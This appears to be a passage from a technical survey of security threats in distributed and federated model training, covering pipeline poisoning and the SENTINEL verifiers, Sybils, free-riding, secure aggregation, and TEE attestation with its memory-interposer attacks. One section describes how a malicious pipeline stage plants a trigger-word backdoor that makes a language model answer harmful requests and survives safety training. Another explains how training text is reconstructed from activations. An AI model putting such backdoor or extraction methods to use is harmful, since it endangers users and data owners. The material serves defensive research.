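Marchal and colleagues argue that a single poisoning worker is a bigger threat under model parallelism than under data parallelism, because changing one layer changes the whole model. Lu and colleagues tested the effect by fine-tuning language models on pipelines of six machines with one malicious stage. This stage either reversed the sign of its activations or replaced its gradients with random noise, with a probability of 0.3 or 0.7.

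The table shows perplexity results for a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 40 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

| Training text | No attack | Activations, 0.3 | Activations, 0.7 | Gradients, 0.3 | Gradients, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 40 | 56 | 2,504 | 25 | 788 |
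| arXiv abstracts | 35 | 29 | 843 | 23 | 275 |
| OpenWebText | 53 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

At a probability of 0.7, the attacks ruined this model on all three datasets. At 0.3, seven of the 12 attacked runs across this model and a smaller one ended with a better perplexity than the run without an attack. Lu and colleagues suspect that the unattacked models had overfitted, or learned their training text too closely. That makes the baseline unreliable for judging small effects.

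The experiment confirms that one stage can destroy a model, but not that the threat is greater than under data parallelism. If a server averages the workers' updates, one data-parallel worker can also move every weight to any value it chooses. Marchal and colleagues are right that the pipeline threat is greater if the data-parallel platform uses a robust aggregation rule, because a single pipeline has no equivalent defence.

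Running several copies of the pipeline reduces the damage, because honest copies dilute the false gradients. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) also reversed the signs of activations, but in a grid with eight workers at each stage. The loss rose from 3.82 to 4.11, which raised perplexity from about 46 to about 61. They trained a different model from scratch, so dilution may not account for all of the difference from the earlier results.

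### Checking what each stage sends

One defence is for each stage to repeat the previous stage's work. In Lu and colleagues' design, each stage keeps a copy of the previous stage's layers and recalculates that stage's output. It also checks the previous stage's reported input against what the stage before that sent. If only one stage is malicious, these checks always reveal tampering, but they do not identify the malicious stage, because it can falsely report its neighbour. The design therefore routes messages through a trusted server, which narrows the source to two stages and skips both for that step. Two malicious neighbours could defeat the scheme, since the second could choose not to report the first's tampering.

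The defended models all ended with much lower perplexity than the attacked ones. They also beat the unattacked models in all eight comparisons, probably because skipping layers reduced overfitting. The tests show that training survives the attack, but they provide little evidence of how much the defence reduces model quality.

SENTINEL avoids repeating the work. It places trusted verifier machines between the stages, and all messages pass through them. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average $m$ of the activations:

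$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,\bar{h}_t$$

Here $\bar{h}_t$ is the average activation across the workers at that stage. The verifier measures, in four ways, how far each worker's activations and gradients are from their running averages. It flags a worker whose distance is unusual compared with recent distances. For example, if the middle half of recent distances lies between 8 and 12 and the median is 10, the usual rule allows a deviation of 1.5 × (12 − 8) = 6, so the verifier flags distances of 4 or less and of 16 or more. SENTINEL adjusts the factor of 1.5 to keep false alarms rare.

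A worker loses its place after five violations, or immediately after an extreme one. When a verifier flags a worker, it also warns the verifiers further along, so they do not flag honest workers for passing on bad values.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested this on a 0.6-billion-parameter language model with 128 workers in the 8-by-16 grid. At every stage except the first and last, a quarter of the workers were malicious, and a quarter of the malicious workers attacked at any one time.

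| What the attackers sent | Loss without checks | Loss with SENTINEL | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values (no attack) | 3.82 | 3.82 | |
| Zeros as activations | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Activations replaced by noise within the normal spread | 7.68 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Random noise as gradients | 9.60 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Gradients replaced by noise within the normal spread | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79% |
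| Gradients with 1% of the signs reversed | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

The running average matters because, when the verifiers instead compared old activations only with the current average across workers, 77% of the workers they flagged were honest and the loss ended at 6.25. SENTINEL also caught every attacker who knew the method and imitated normal values by keeping a similar running average.

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too subtle to detect do little harm. That holds if the aim is to stop an attacker from ruining the run, but the undetected attack in the last row corresponds to a perplexity of 54 instead of 46, which would matter to anyone paying for a large model.

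SENTINEL was less reliable in some of the larger tests. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, it caught every worker that sent old activations, but only 37.5% of the workers it flagged were malicious. Three of the eight workers (37.5%) at each affected stage were malicious, so flagging every worker at those stages would have given the same result. On a model with 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, it caught 69% of the attackers, and the loss ended at 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

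SENTINEL also depends on several strong assumptions. The verifiers, the first and last stages, and every worker during the first 1,000 steps must be honest, and so must a majority at each stage afterwards. If an operator assigns workers to stages at random, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that every stage has an honest majority with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ when the number of malicious workers $b$ satisfies

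$$b \le \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}}$$

where $p$ is the number of stages and $d$ the number of workers at each. With 16 stages and a required certainty of 99%, the formula allows 492 malicious workers out of 1,600, but only five out of 256. For the eight-by-16 grid in the experiment, the limit is negative, so the proof guarantees nothing. The formula is cautious and the true odds are better, but small groups at each stage are clearly a weakness.

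Repeating all the work to verify it would catch more attackers but use half of the machines. An operator who needs certainty about a few stages could duplicate only those.

### A backdoor planted by one stage

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that an attacker who controls a middle stage can plant a backdoor without seeing the model's input or output text. They divided a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters into four stages of four layers each, gave the attacker control of the second, and fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance.

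Before the job starts, the attacker downloads the same public model and trains only the second stage's layers, to make the model answer harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger word and refuse them otherwise. The attacker then subtracts the original weights from the new ones. During the real job, the attacker adds a tenth of this difference to its own layers every 25 steps until it has added the whole difference.

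The finished model gave harmful answers to 94% of unsafe prompts that contained the trigger, compared with 20% for a model fine-tuned without an attack. The validation loss, measured on text held back from training, hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only the loss would see nothing wrong. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of unsafe prompts. Adding the whole difference at the start was less effective because the same safety training then removed the backdoor.

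The attacker has to know the base model and which of the model's layers it will hold. The base model is usually public in this kind of training, and an attacker unsure which layers it will hold could, with extra work, prepare a version for each possible stage. Ersoy and colleagues tested only one small model and no defences.

SENTINEL might well miss this attack because the activations could look normal on ordinary finance questions. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave such attacks outside its scope. Duplicating layers would reveal the changed weights if the copy calculated its own updates, but a copy that took its weights from the attacker would also contain the backdoor. In a replicated pipeline, the attacker's change would also have to survive averaging with honest copies of the same stage. The attacker could scale up the change, as in model replacement, but a robust aggregation rule might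 then reject it.

### Reconstructing the training data from activations

Marchal and colleagues expect model parallelism to reduce leaks in general, because most workers see only intermediate values. They single out the nodes that hold the input layer, which could leak the whole dataset. This is correct for a single pipeline, since every example enters through stage 1. In language-model training, the last stage usually has the text as well, because the target for each token is the next token. A data owner could run the first and last stages on its own machines and rent machines for the middle stages.

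That arrangement protects the data much less than it seems to. Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, reconstructed private text from the activations that reached the third of six stages. The attacker followed the protocol throughout and worked in three steps:

1. It ran public text through the early layers of the public base model and recorded the activations.
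2. It trained a second model to turn those activations back into the text.
3. It applied this second model to the activations it received during the real job.

The method works because fine-tuning changes the early layers very little, so the public model's activations closely resemble those of the fine-tuned model. Dai and colleagues trained for five passes over the private data to make the two models differ more. They still recovered most of the words from three models with up to 8 billion parameters. On a set of personal records, word overlap with the original was between 0.80 and 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. With GPT2-XL, the attack recovered 62% of the email addresses exactly.

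Activations are easier to invert than gradients in this setting. Searching for data that match a gradient requires the whole model, but a stage holds only part of it. Large batches also give less protection, because a pipeline sends separate activations for each example instead of one average over the batch. The attack needs a public base model, so it would be harder against a model trained from scratch, whose early layers the attacker does not have.

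With eight copies of the pipeline, each input stage sees an eighth of the data per pass, though it sees more over time if the platform reshuffles the data between passes. The other stages in each pipeline receive activations for the same eighth. Replication therefore limits how much an intruder on one machine can steal, but it increases the number of machines an intruder could steal data from.

### When a stage stalls

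Marchal and colleagues also claim that one unavailable worker stops model-parallel training completely, which is true of a single pipeline. If stage 2 stops responding, stage 3 has nothing to process and stage 1 receives no gradients. A parameter server can drop a data-parallel worker and continue, because the others hold the same weights. But the only other copy of stage 2's weights may be in the last checkpoint, in which case the operator has to load them onto a spare machine and repeat the training steps since then. Lu and colleagues' method of skipping stages could keep the job running in the meantime, although they tested it only against tampering.

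When each stage has copies, a stalled worker slows the job instead of stopping it, and the size of the slowdown depends on how batches are routed. Suppose four workers stall in the eight-by-16 grid, each at a different stage and in a different pipeline. If every batch must stay in its own pipeline, half of the pipelines stop. SWARM, a framework for training on unreliable machines, can send a batch to any available worker that holds the next stage. Every stage still has at least seven of its eight workers, so the platform loses only about an eighth of its speed. Dolatabadi and colleagues advise the model's owner to keep at least one trusted worker at every stage, so that the job can continue even if all the volunteers leave.

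### Splitting a single layer

Suppose two tensor-parallel workers share a layer that should output 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. One worker calculates 6, the other calculates 4, and an all-reduce adds them. If the second worker is malicious, it can change the output to −10 by sending −16. This resembles the attack on the mean, but using the median would not prevent it, because 6 and 4 are different parts of one sum and honest workers' values need not match.

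Marchal and colleagues note that when a model is split across its layers and used only for inference, each node sees part of the input and part of the prediction. Common forms of tensor-parallel training expose more, because every worker in the group receives the complete sum after the all-reduce. A curious worker could therefore try to invert the activations of any layer the group holds. A stalled worker also stops its whole group, because the sum is incomplete without its part.

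Tensor parallelism needs very fast links, so engineers usually keep each tensor-parallel group inside one server or a few closely connected ones. The members of a group then normally have the same owner, so the operator can draw the trust boundary around the group instead of through it.

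## Participants outside one organisation: federated and open internet training

An operator can examine a misbehaving machine that it owns, but when the workers belong to other people, it usually can't inspect their data, the code they actually run or their hardware. The participants may also distrust the operator and one another. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (Lee, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a federation with all of these problems. Chip manufacturers could jointly train a model that reads microscope images of circuits to help find malicious changes to a chip. But the possible members, such as TSMC, Intel and Samsung, are competitors, and the images show designs they want to keep secret.

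The threats depend heavily on who takes part. The sizes given below for phones and institutions follow *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021).

| | Phones | Institutions | Volunteers and paid strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Thousands to billions | 2 to 100 | Hundreds in the 40-day run described earlier |
| Who takes part in a round | A small random selection | Everyone | Whoever is online |
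| What ties them to an identity | Checks by the app and the device | A contract | Often only an account or a deposit |
| Whose data they use | Their own | Their own | Usually public data |
| Likely reason to cheat | Sabotage | Curiosity about the other members | Payment without work |

Participants' behaviour is hard to predict even when the operator knows who they are. RTAU's *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), a UK government blog post, warns that designers often cannot be sure whether attackers will only eavesdrop or will actively interfere. A wrong guess can leave the system with too little protection.

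### False identities

Robust rules such as the median rely on an honest majority. An attacker can remove that majority by registering many times under different names, creating false identities called Sybils. If eight honest volunteers join a job with open registration, eight Sybils are enough to take away their majority, and the attacker may be able to run all eight on one computer.

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) distinguishes fake clients from compromised ones, which are real users' devices that an attacker has taken over. Fake clients are cheap because one machine can emulate many phones. Compromised clients cost more, but they hold real data, which helps the attacker imitate honest updates.

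Fake clients can do damage without any data. In an attack called MPAF, the attacker picks a useless model with random weights $w'$, and every fake client sends

$$\lambda\,(w' - w)$$

where $w$ is the current model and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. Suppose one weight is 2, its value in the useless model is −1, and 10 of 100 clients are fake. With $\lambda = 10$, each fake client sends 10 × (−1 − 2) = −30. If the honest updates are close to zero, the mean is −3 and the weight becomes −1, as the attacker intended. If the server clipped every update to a length of 1, the ten fake clients could move this weight by only 0.1.

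Mozaffari and colleagues also propose a hybrid attack, in which the attacker takes over a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the generated images to craft updates for many fake clients. They consider this plausible for cameras and routers, because an attacker can buy access to networks of hijacked devices. For Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri, they expect only compromised clients, since both have protections against fake clients.

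The usual way to limit Sybils is to make each identity harder to obtain. Hospitals sign a contract to join, and an open network can demand a deposit that participants lose if they are caught cheating. With a deposit of $100 per identity and 1,000 honest participants, an attacker would have to deposit about $100,000 to gain a majority, but would get the money back if nobody detected the attack.

### Free-riding

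A free-rider joins to get the model or a payment without doing the work. Instead of training, it can send back zeros or a little random noise. This makes each step too short, just as counting a missing update as zero does.

Defences against poisoning are poorly suited to detecting free-riders. A limit on update size doesn't catch a free-rider, because its updates are small. Krum, which selects the update closest to the others, could even select a free-rider's update. Late in training, honest updates scatter around zero, so an update of exactly zero may be the closest. If Krum selected it, the model would not change in that step.

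A hospital that free-rides, using the shared model without contributing real work, risks losing its place in the federation. Free-riding is more tempting on a network that pays for computing, because one person can collect many payments through fake identities, known as Sybils. The operator of such a network has to verify the work, for example by repeating some of it.

### Participants who spy on each other

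In a federation of two hospitals, each can recover the other's update by subtracting its own contribution from the change in the model, even under secure aggregation. With eight hospitals, each can recover only the sum of the other seven updates. Differential privacy can help because the noise it adds remains after the subtraction.

Lee and colleagues showed that an attacker who follows the protocol can recover chip images from the updates, although high resolution and a more complex model made this harder. Valadi and colleagues had little success recovering images from the updates of most modern image classifiers, so the risk seems to depend on the type of model and how clients train it.

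A competitor can also learn about another member's data without reconstructing an image. A membership inference attack tests whether particular data were in the training set. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that is much more confident about chips made with a 32-nanometre process than about those made with a 90-nanometre process. A competitor could conclude that another member had probably contributed 32-nanometre designs.

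### What share of clients an attacker can control

Earlier researchers often tested attacks that required 20% to 50% of clients to be malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. They put the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for attackers who only corrupt the data on devices, and 0.01% for attackers who break into devices and send false updates.

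They base these limits partly on cost. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, or rent or build a network of hijacked ones. They would also have to avoid detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Someone with that many phones could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach more than 10% of the phones, but could probably control the server as well.

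Shejwalkar and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on a server that uses the plain mean, with datasets of handwritten characters (FEMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase).

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | 0.1% of clients with corrupted data | 0.01% of clients sending false updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
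| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging of client updates is highly robust in practice. Their results for corrupted data support this, but those for false updates are less reassuring. Compromising one client in 10,000 reduced accuracy on FEMNIST by ten percentage points, and they describe losses of three to seven points as significant for a commercial service. Their case for simple defences is stronger, because with robust rules, including clipping, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings even when 1% of clients were compromised.

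These tests cover only attacks that reduce overall accuracy, and they assume the operator has already kept out Sybils. Backdoors can work with very few clients. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment, updates from eight Reddit users, also about 0.01% of the total, planted a backdoor, but the server had no defence.

The limits also fit large apps much better than small ones. At $25 a phone, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, which a government could easily afford. For an app with 10,000 users, 0.1% is ten phones, or $250.

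Later papers have not settled on a realistic share of malicious clients. *BadSampler* (2024) presents an attack designed to work within the settings that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend. *XFED* (2026) still tests shares from 1% to 30%. Against the robust aggregation rule SignGuard, its measure of damage rose from 22 with 5% malicious clients to 73 with 20%.

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat 1% to 10% as realistic, up to 1,000 times the 0.01% limit. They still agree that researchers tend to exaggerate the threat. In their tests, the server selected 10 of 100 clients at random in each round, and clients differed in data, computing power and connections. The attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset, and several either stopped working or noticeably reduced the model's normal accuracy.

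Random client selection is a weaker obstacle to an attacker who controls several clients than to one who controls a single client. Chen and colleagues argue that it is a major obstacle, and calculate that an attack lasting five rounds has only a 0.001% chance of happening when the server selects a tenth of the clients each round. Their figure is the chance that the server selects one particular client in five consecutive rounds. If 10 of the 100 clients are malicious, the server selects at least one of them in 67% of rounds, and the chance of this happening in five consecutive rounds is about 13%.

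None of these percentages suits a small federation, where one compromised hospital out of eight is 12.5% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates from institutions unlikely, because the members are bound by contract and professionals maintain their software. However, a contract does not deter an intruder in a hospital's network.

### Why unequal data weakens robust aggregation

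Suppose eight hospitals train a model together and one of them is malicious. If the seven honest hospitals treat similar patients, they might send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. If they treat different patients, five general hospitals might send 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, while two children's hospitals send −1.4 and −1.6. The mean of the honest updates is 1.0 in both cases.

Now the malicious hospital sends −1.0. When the hospitals have similar patients, this value is far from all the others, and the server can safely reject it. When their patients differ, it is closer to the median than the values from the two children's hospitals, so a filter that rejects it for its distance from the median would also reject both of theirs. To keep every honest update, the server has to accept anything from −1.6 to 2.2.

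An attacker who knows this can send the lowest acceptable value, which is 0.8 with similar patients and −1.6 with different ones. The aggregation rules then give these results:

| Rule | Similar patients | Different patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.975 | 0.675 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.85 |
| Trimmed mean ($f = 2$) | 0.975 | 1.075 |
| Krum ($f = 2$) | 1.0 | 2.0 |

With different patients, the attacker moves the mean 13 times as far from 1.0. The median and Krum effectively leave out the children's hospitals and stay close to the general ones, so the finished model would probably work badly for children, even though the attacker did little to cause this. The trimmed mean does well here only because it happens to keep one of the children's hospitals.

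Krum's weakness also appears in larger tests. When Shejwalkar and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unequally among 1,000 clients, the mean and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy. The median reached 84.2%, but Krum reached only 46.9%.

Dang and colleagues describe two partial remedies that average some updates before applying the robust rule. Bucketing groups the updates randomly and averages each group. If a general hospital's 2.0 and a children's hospital's −1.4 are grouped together, their average is 0.3, which looks less extreme than −1.4. But pairing eight hospitals leaves only four values, so one malicious hospital corrupts a quarter of them instead of an eighth. Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with an average of the updates closest to it. This keeps the number of values the same, but a malicious update can enter several averages.

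### The conflict between privacy and robustness

Robust rules need to compare individual updates, but secure aggregation hides them. In the earlier example of masking, clients A, B and C had gradients of −2, −6 and −1 and sent the masked values 56, 21 and 14. The median of the masked values is 21, which gives no information about the median gradient, −2. If B added 30 to its gradient, the server's sum would be wrong by 30, and the server could not trace the error to B. *ByzSFL* (2025) points out that encryption makes it difficult to apply even a simple limit on the size of each update.

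Differential privacy leaves individual updates visible, but its noise weakens robust aggregation, especially in large models. Guerraoui and colleagues calculate the effect for MDA, a rule that averages the most tightly clustered group of updates. With batch size $b$ and $d$ parameters, they can guarantee resilience only if the Byzantine share of workers is at most of the order of

$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{d} + b}$$

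Ignoring constant factors, the limit with a batch of 100 examples is 50% for a model with 10,000 parameters, 9% for 1 million and 1% for 100 million.

The proof relies on a condition that is sufficient but not necessary, so a robust rule might still work beyond this limit. But Guerraoui and colleagues also studied simpler problems with strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum. On these problems, the noise can make the training error grow in proportion to the number of parameters, whichever robust rule the server uses. Without the noise, the error does not depend on the number of parameters.

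### Ways round the conflict and their costs

One solution is for clients to prove that their hidden updates are acceptable. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Armadillo* (2025) describes an earlier protocol, ACORN, that uses such proofs roughly as follows:

1. Each client masks its update and sends a commitment, which fixes the hidden values so that the client can't change them later.
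2. The client proves that the whole update and each of its parameters are within set limits, and that it added the mask correctly.
3. The server and the clients check that the total mask the server subtracts agrees with the commitments.

In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), clients submit a separate commitment for every parameter. At a common size of 32 bytes each, the commitments for a 2.7-million-parameter model would take up about 86 megabytes per client in every round, eight times the size of the update itself at 4 bytes per parameter. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that practical systems tend to prove simple statements to limit the work for clients.

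Limiting the size of each update would not stop Baruch and colleagues' attack, which keeps malicious updates within the normal variation among honest ones. It may be enough for federated learning on phones, however, since Shejwalkar and colleagues found that clipping updates to a maximum size protected about as well as more complicated rules.

The operator can also divide the clients into groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and take the median of the group averages. This needs no new cryptography, but it hides each client among fewer others. It also tolerates fewer attackers, because a single attacker can corrupt a group's average. If 1,000 clients are divided into 50 random groups of 20 and 3% of the clients are malicious, about 46% of the groups contain at least one malicious client. At 4%, about 56% of the groups do, so the median is no longer reliable because honest groups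 are in the minority.

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, keep the individual updates visible but use noise that mostly cancels. Each pair of clients shares secret random numbers that cancel in the sum, as the masks do in secure aggregation. Each client also adds a smaller amount of noise of its own, which stays in the sum and protects the result. The server then filters the noisy updates:

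1. It finds the direction in which the updates differ most.
2. It reduces the weight of the updates that are furthest from the average in that direction.
3. It repeats this until it has removed enough weight, then uses the average from the round in which the updates differed least.

CafCor, a method from Allouah and colleagues, performed much better than having each client add ordinary noise. When few clients were malicious, it came close to what a fully trusted server could achieve. The pairwise noise cancels fully only if the server gives every client the same weight, so filtering leaves some of it behind. Malicious clients can also tell the server the secrets they share with others, which removes part of the honest clients' protection. CafCor was tested only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two collections of very small images, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on models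 with billions of parameters.

In principle, the server could run a robust rule on encrypted updates. Allouah and colleagues explain that cryptography handles averages efficiently but is slow for medians and comparisons between neighbours. Filtering the updates inside a trusted execution environment avoids this slowdown, but clients then have to trust the hardware and the code it runs.

### Federations of institutions in 2025 and 2026

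Few platforms use these methods by default. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms from industry and universities, and only three include a robust aggregation rule such as Krum. More than half of the industrial platforms do not offer secure aggregation.

*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutions are putting federated training into regular use. In one project, three US nuclear security laboratories (Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos) tested their system on Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. They then used it to train models on proprietary data from all three laboratories, on classified machines that include the supercomputer El Capitan. In another project, four US supercomputing systems with more than 1,700 GPUs fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry problems.

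Kotevska and colleagues organise the protection of such a federation around three questions:

- Who can connect? The operator answers this with identity checks, certificates and keys.
- What can move? In the nuclear laboratories' project, only model weights leave a site. Other federations may add secure aggregation or differential privacy, depending on the threat.
- Where can it run? The most sensitive work may need protected hardware that can prove which code it is running.

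Access checks stop most Sybils, because the members know one another, but they don't detect an intruder who has taken over a member's systems. The chemistry project used ordinary averaging, so such an intruder could control the average with one large update. Krum would be a poor replacement because the sites specialised in different problems, such as chemical reactions at one and molecular properties at another. Clipping would be easier to add.

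The members must also decide whether to run code that others wrote. If each site reviews all the code itself, the sites repeat each other's work, while a single central reviewer becomes a bottleneck that everyone must trust. Kotevska and colleagues prefer a system in which several reviewers sign the software and each site chooses whose signatures to accept. This would help protect a laboratory from a server operator who distributes a malicious training program.

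The evidence for privacy is weaker. Kotevska and colleagues report that improved forms of differential privacy have worked only in controlled tests, not on deployed systems of this size. Nobody has established how much the shared weights reveal at that scale, or shown that a leaked copy could be traced to the member responsible.

Custom designs make federated systems harder to test against attackers. In the RTAU interviews, Mat Weldon of the UK's Office for National Statistics says that designing a new federated system is easier than testing it, because every part needs its own tests. Michael Fenton of the data company Trūata adds that small flaws often arise when designers save time and money by adding privacy features to an existing system.

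### Language-model training over the open internet

Projects that train language models with volunteers or paid strangers cannot rely on contracts in the same way. Pluralis, Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Gensyn each make different assumptions about their participants.

Pluralis, whose researchers developed SENTINEL, splits the model into pipeline stages so that no single volunteer holds all of it. This removes one motive for free-riding, that of leaving with a copy of the model, but only if nobody controls a machine at every stage. If a job had 16 stages and assigned newcomers to them at random, an attacker would need 54 identities on average to have a machine at every stage. These Sybil identities would also threaten the honest majority that SENTINEL needs at each stage.

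In Prime Intellect's 2025 training run for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, outside contributors used the current model to generate answers for reinforcement learning but did not compute the updates. The project assumed that some might cheat, so it checked their answers before training on them. Contributors could not send false gradients, but they could still try to influence the model through their answers.

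On Nous Research's Psyche network, participants compute the updates themselves. A program on a public blockchain coordinates the training, and randomly chosen participants act as witnesses who confirm which updates arrived. This helps detect participants who send nothing. But an update can arrive on time and still be false, so the network also needs honest participants or a separate check on their work.

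Gensyn's verification system, Verde, gives the same job to several providers and uses a referee to settle disagreements. It assumes at least one provider is honest. If the network chose two providers at random for each job, an attacker with 30% of the identities would control both in about 9% of jobs, and one with 60% would do so in about 36%. Verde's guarantee therefore depends on how expensive it is to create another identity.

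## Checking what a remote node did: attestation and recomputation

Contracts, deposits and honest majorities depend on how participants choose to behave. An operator can rely less on these safeguards if it can check what participants' machines did. It can use attestation, in which the hardware provides signed evidence of which program is running, or recomputation, in which the operator repeats some of the work and compares the results.

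### A signed report before the keys

Suppose the bank trains its fraud model on rented machines and does not want the cloud provider to read its customer records. It can rent machines with a trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected hardware mentioned earlier. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine by encrypting its memory, while Intel's older SGX protects a single program. NVIDIA has a similar mode for GPUs. Before a worker receives any data, the two sides go through these steps:

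1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor records a hash of the software it loads, called a measurement. The GPU measures its own firmware.
2. The virtual machine generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
3. The bank sends a random number. The machine returns a report with this number, the measurement and the public key, signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The GPU signs a separate report. The random number proves that the reports are fresh.
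4. The bank checks the signatures and compares the measurements with those of the software it has approved.
5. If they match, the bank encrypts the key to its dataset with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes attestation as a signed statement that the TEE ran the code the customer wanted. Attestation also helps with a problem from the section on messages, where an intruder on the scheduler could copy every worker's private key. Each worker creates its own key inside the TEE, so the scheduler never has a copy.

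If the hardware works as intended, the provider's staff and other tenants cannot read the worker's memory, and the worker's owner cannot change its program without being detected. A worker that sends −15 instead of its real gradient would need different code, which would have a different measurement. The owner could still supply false records, so attestation limits a malicious federated client to poisoning its data. Bouaziz and colleagues found data poisoning less reliable than sending false gradients.

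A matching measurement does not show that the code is safe. If the bank approves an image with an open remote-call interface, an intruder can enter the TEE through it without changing the attestation report. The provider can also switch the machine off at any time, so attestation does not protect availability.

Outsiders have trouble checking the GPU's part in attestation. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together the design from scattered documents, because only the GPU's kernel module is open source, and it offers only informed guesses about some parts. The paper also describes experiments on the kernel module and security problems that were reported to NVIDIA. Federations face a further difficulty because, as Kotevska and colleagues note, there are no shared standards for attestation. Hospitals with hardware from different manufacturers would have to agree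 on their own rules for accepting each other's reports.

### What protection costs on several GPUs

Running GPUs in trusted execution environments (TEEs) can greatly slow training when the GPUs exchange gradients. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) reports that with four protected GPUs, a training step took eight times as long on average as without protection, and 41.6 times as long for the worst-affected model.

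Only the GPU and its own memory are inside the protected area, so for every message in an all-reduce, the sending GPU has to encrypt the data and the receiving GPU has to decrypt it and check that nobody has altered it. In a ring of eight workers, each slice of the gradient makes 14 hops, and the GPUs repeat this work at every hop. The overhead is greater for larger models because they need more all-reduce operations per step.

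Newer hardware may be much faster. NVIDIA says that its Blackwell GPUs also protect the direct links between GPUs, with almost the same throughput as in unprotected mode. Because this is the manufacturer's claim, the bank would be wise to time its own job in both modes before signing a contract.

### Physical attacks on protected hardware

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the key that signs the report. In 2025, several groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can steal these keys cheaply. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

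*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for recording memory traffic, built from second-hand equipment for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attack works because server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value. Suppose a program signs a report by looking up one of 16 table entries for every four bits of its secret key. The attacker records each entry's encrypted value as the program fills the table, then watches which entry the program reads at each lookup. For a 256-bit key, 64 lookups reveal the whole key without the attacker having to break the encryption.

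In this way, Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted. With this key, they could sign reports for programs running outside any TEE. They also presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, which let them run GPU workloads without protection and still pass the checks. In the bank's procedure, step 4 would succeed and the attacker would receive the dataset key in step 5.

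The table compares this attack with others from 2025 and 2026. Two of them need no physical access.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | An interposer on older DDR4 memory | Secrets from Intel SGX, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | An interposer on DDR4 memory | Reading and changing memory that SGX protects |
| TEE.fail (2025) | An interposer on current DDR5 memory and control of the operating-system kernel | Forged Intel reports, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
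| SEV firmware attack (2026) | Physical access | Possibly running code on AMD's security processor |
| TDXRay (2026) | Control of the host's software | Clues about data in a protected virtual machine |
| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the host's software | Reading and changing the memory of AMD virtual machines, and forged reports |

The interposer for Battering RAM cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of its developers work.

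Intel and AMD do not regard the interposer attacks as flaws they have to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a report co-written by members of the Battering RAM team. For that type of attack, Intel points to an optional integrity check on its newer server processors, but this does not stop an attacker who only watches the memory.

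AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) also places the firmware attack outside the threat model, but lists updates that AMD released between November 2025 and April 2026. The memory encryption is harder to change. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel cannot update it on existing processors, so they expect interposer attacks to remain possible for some time.

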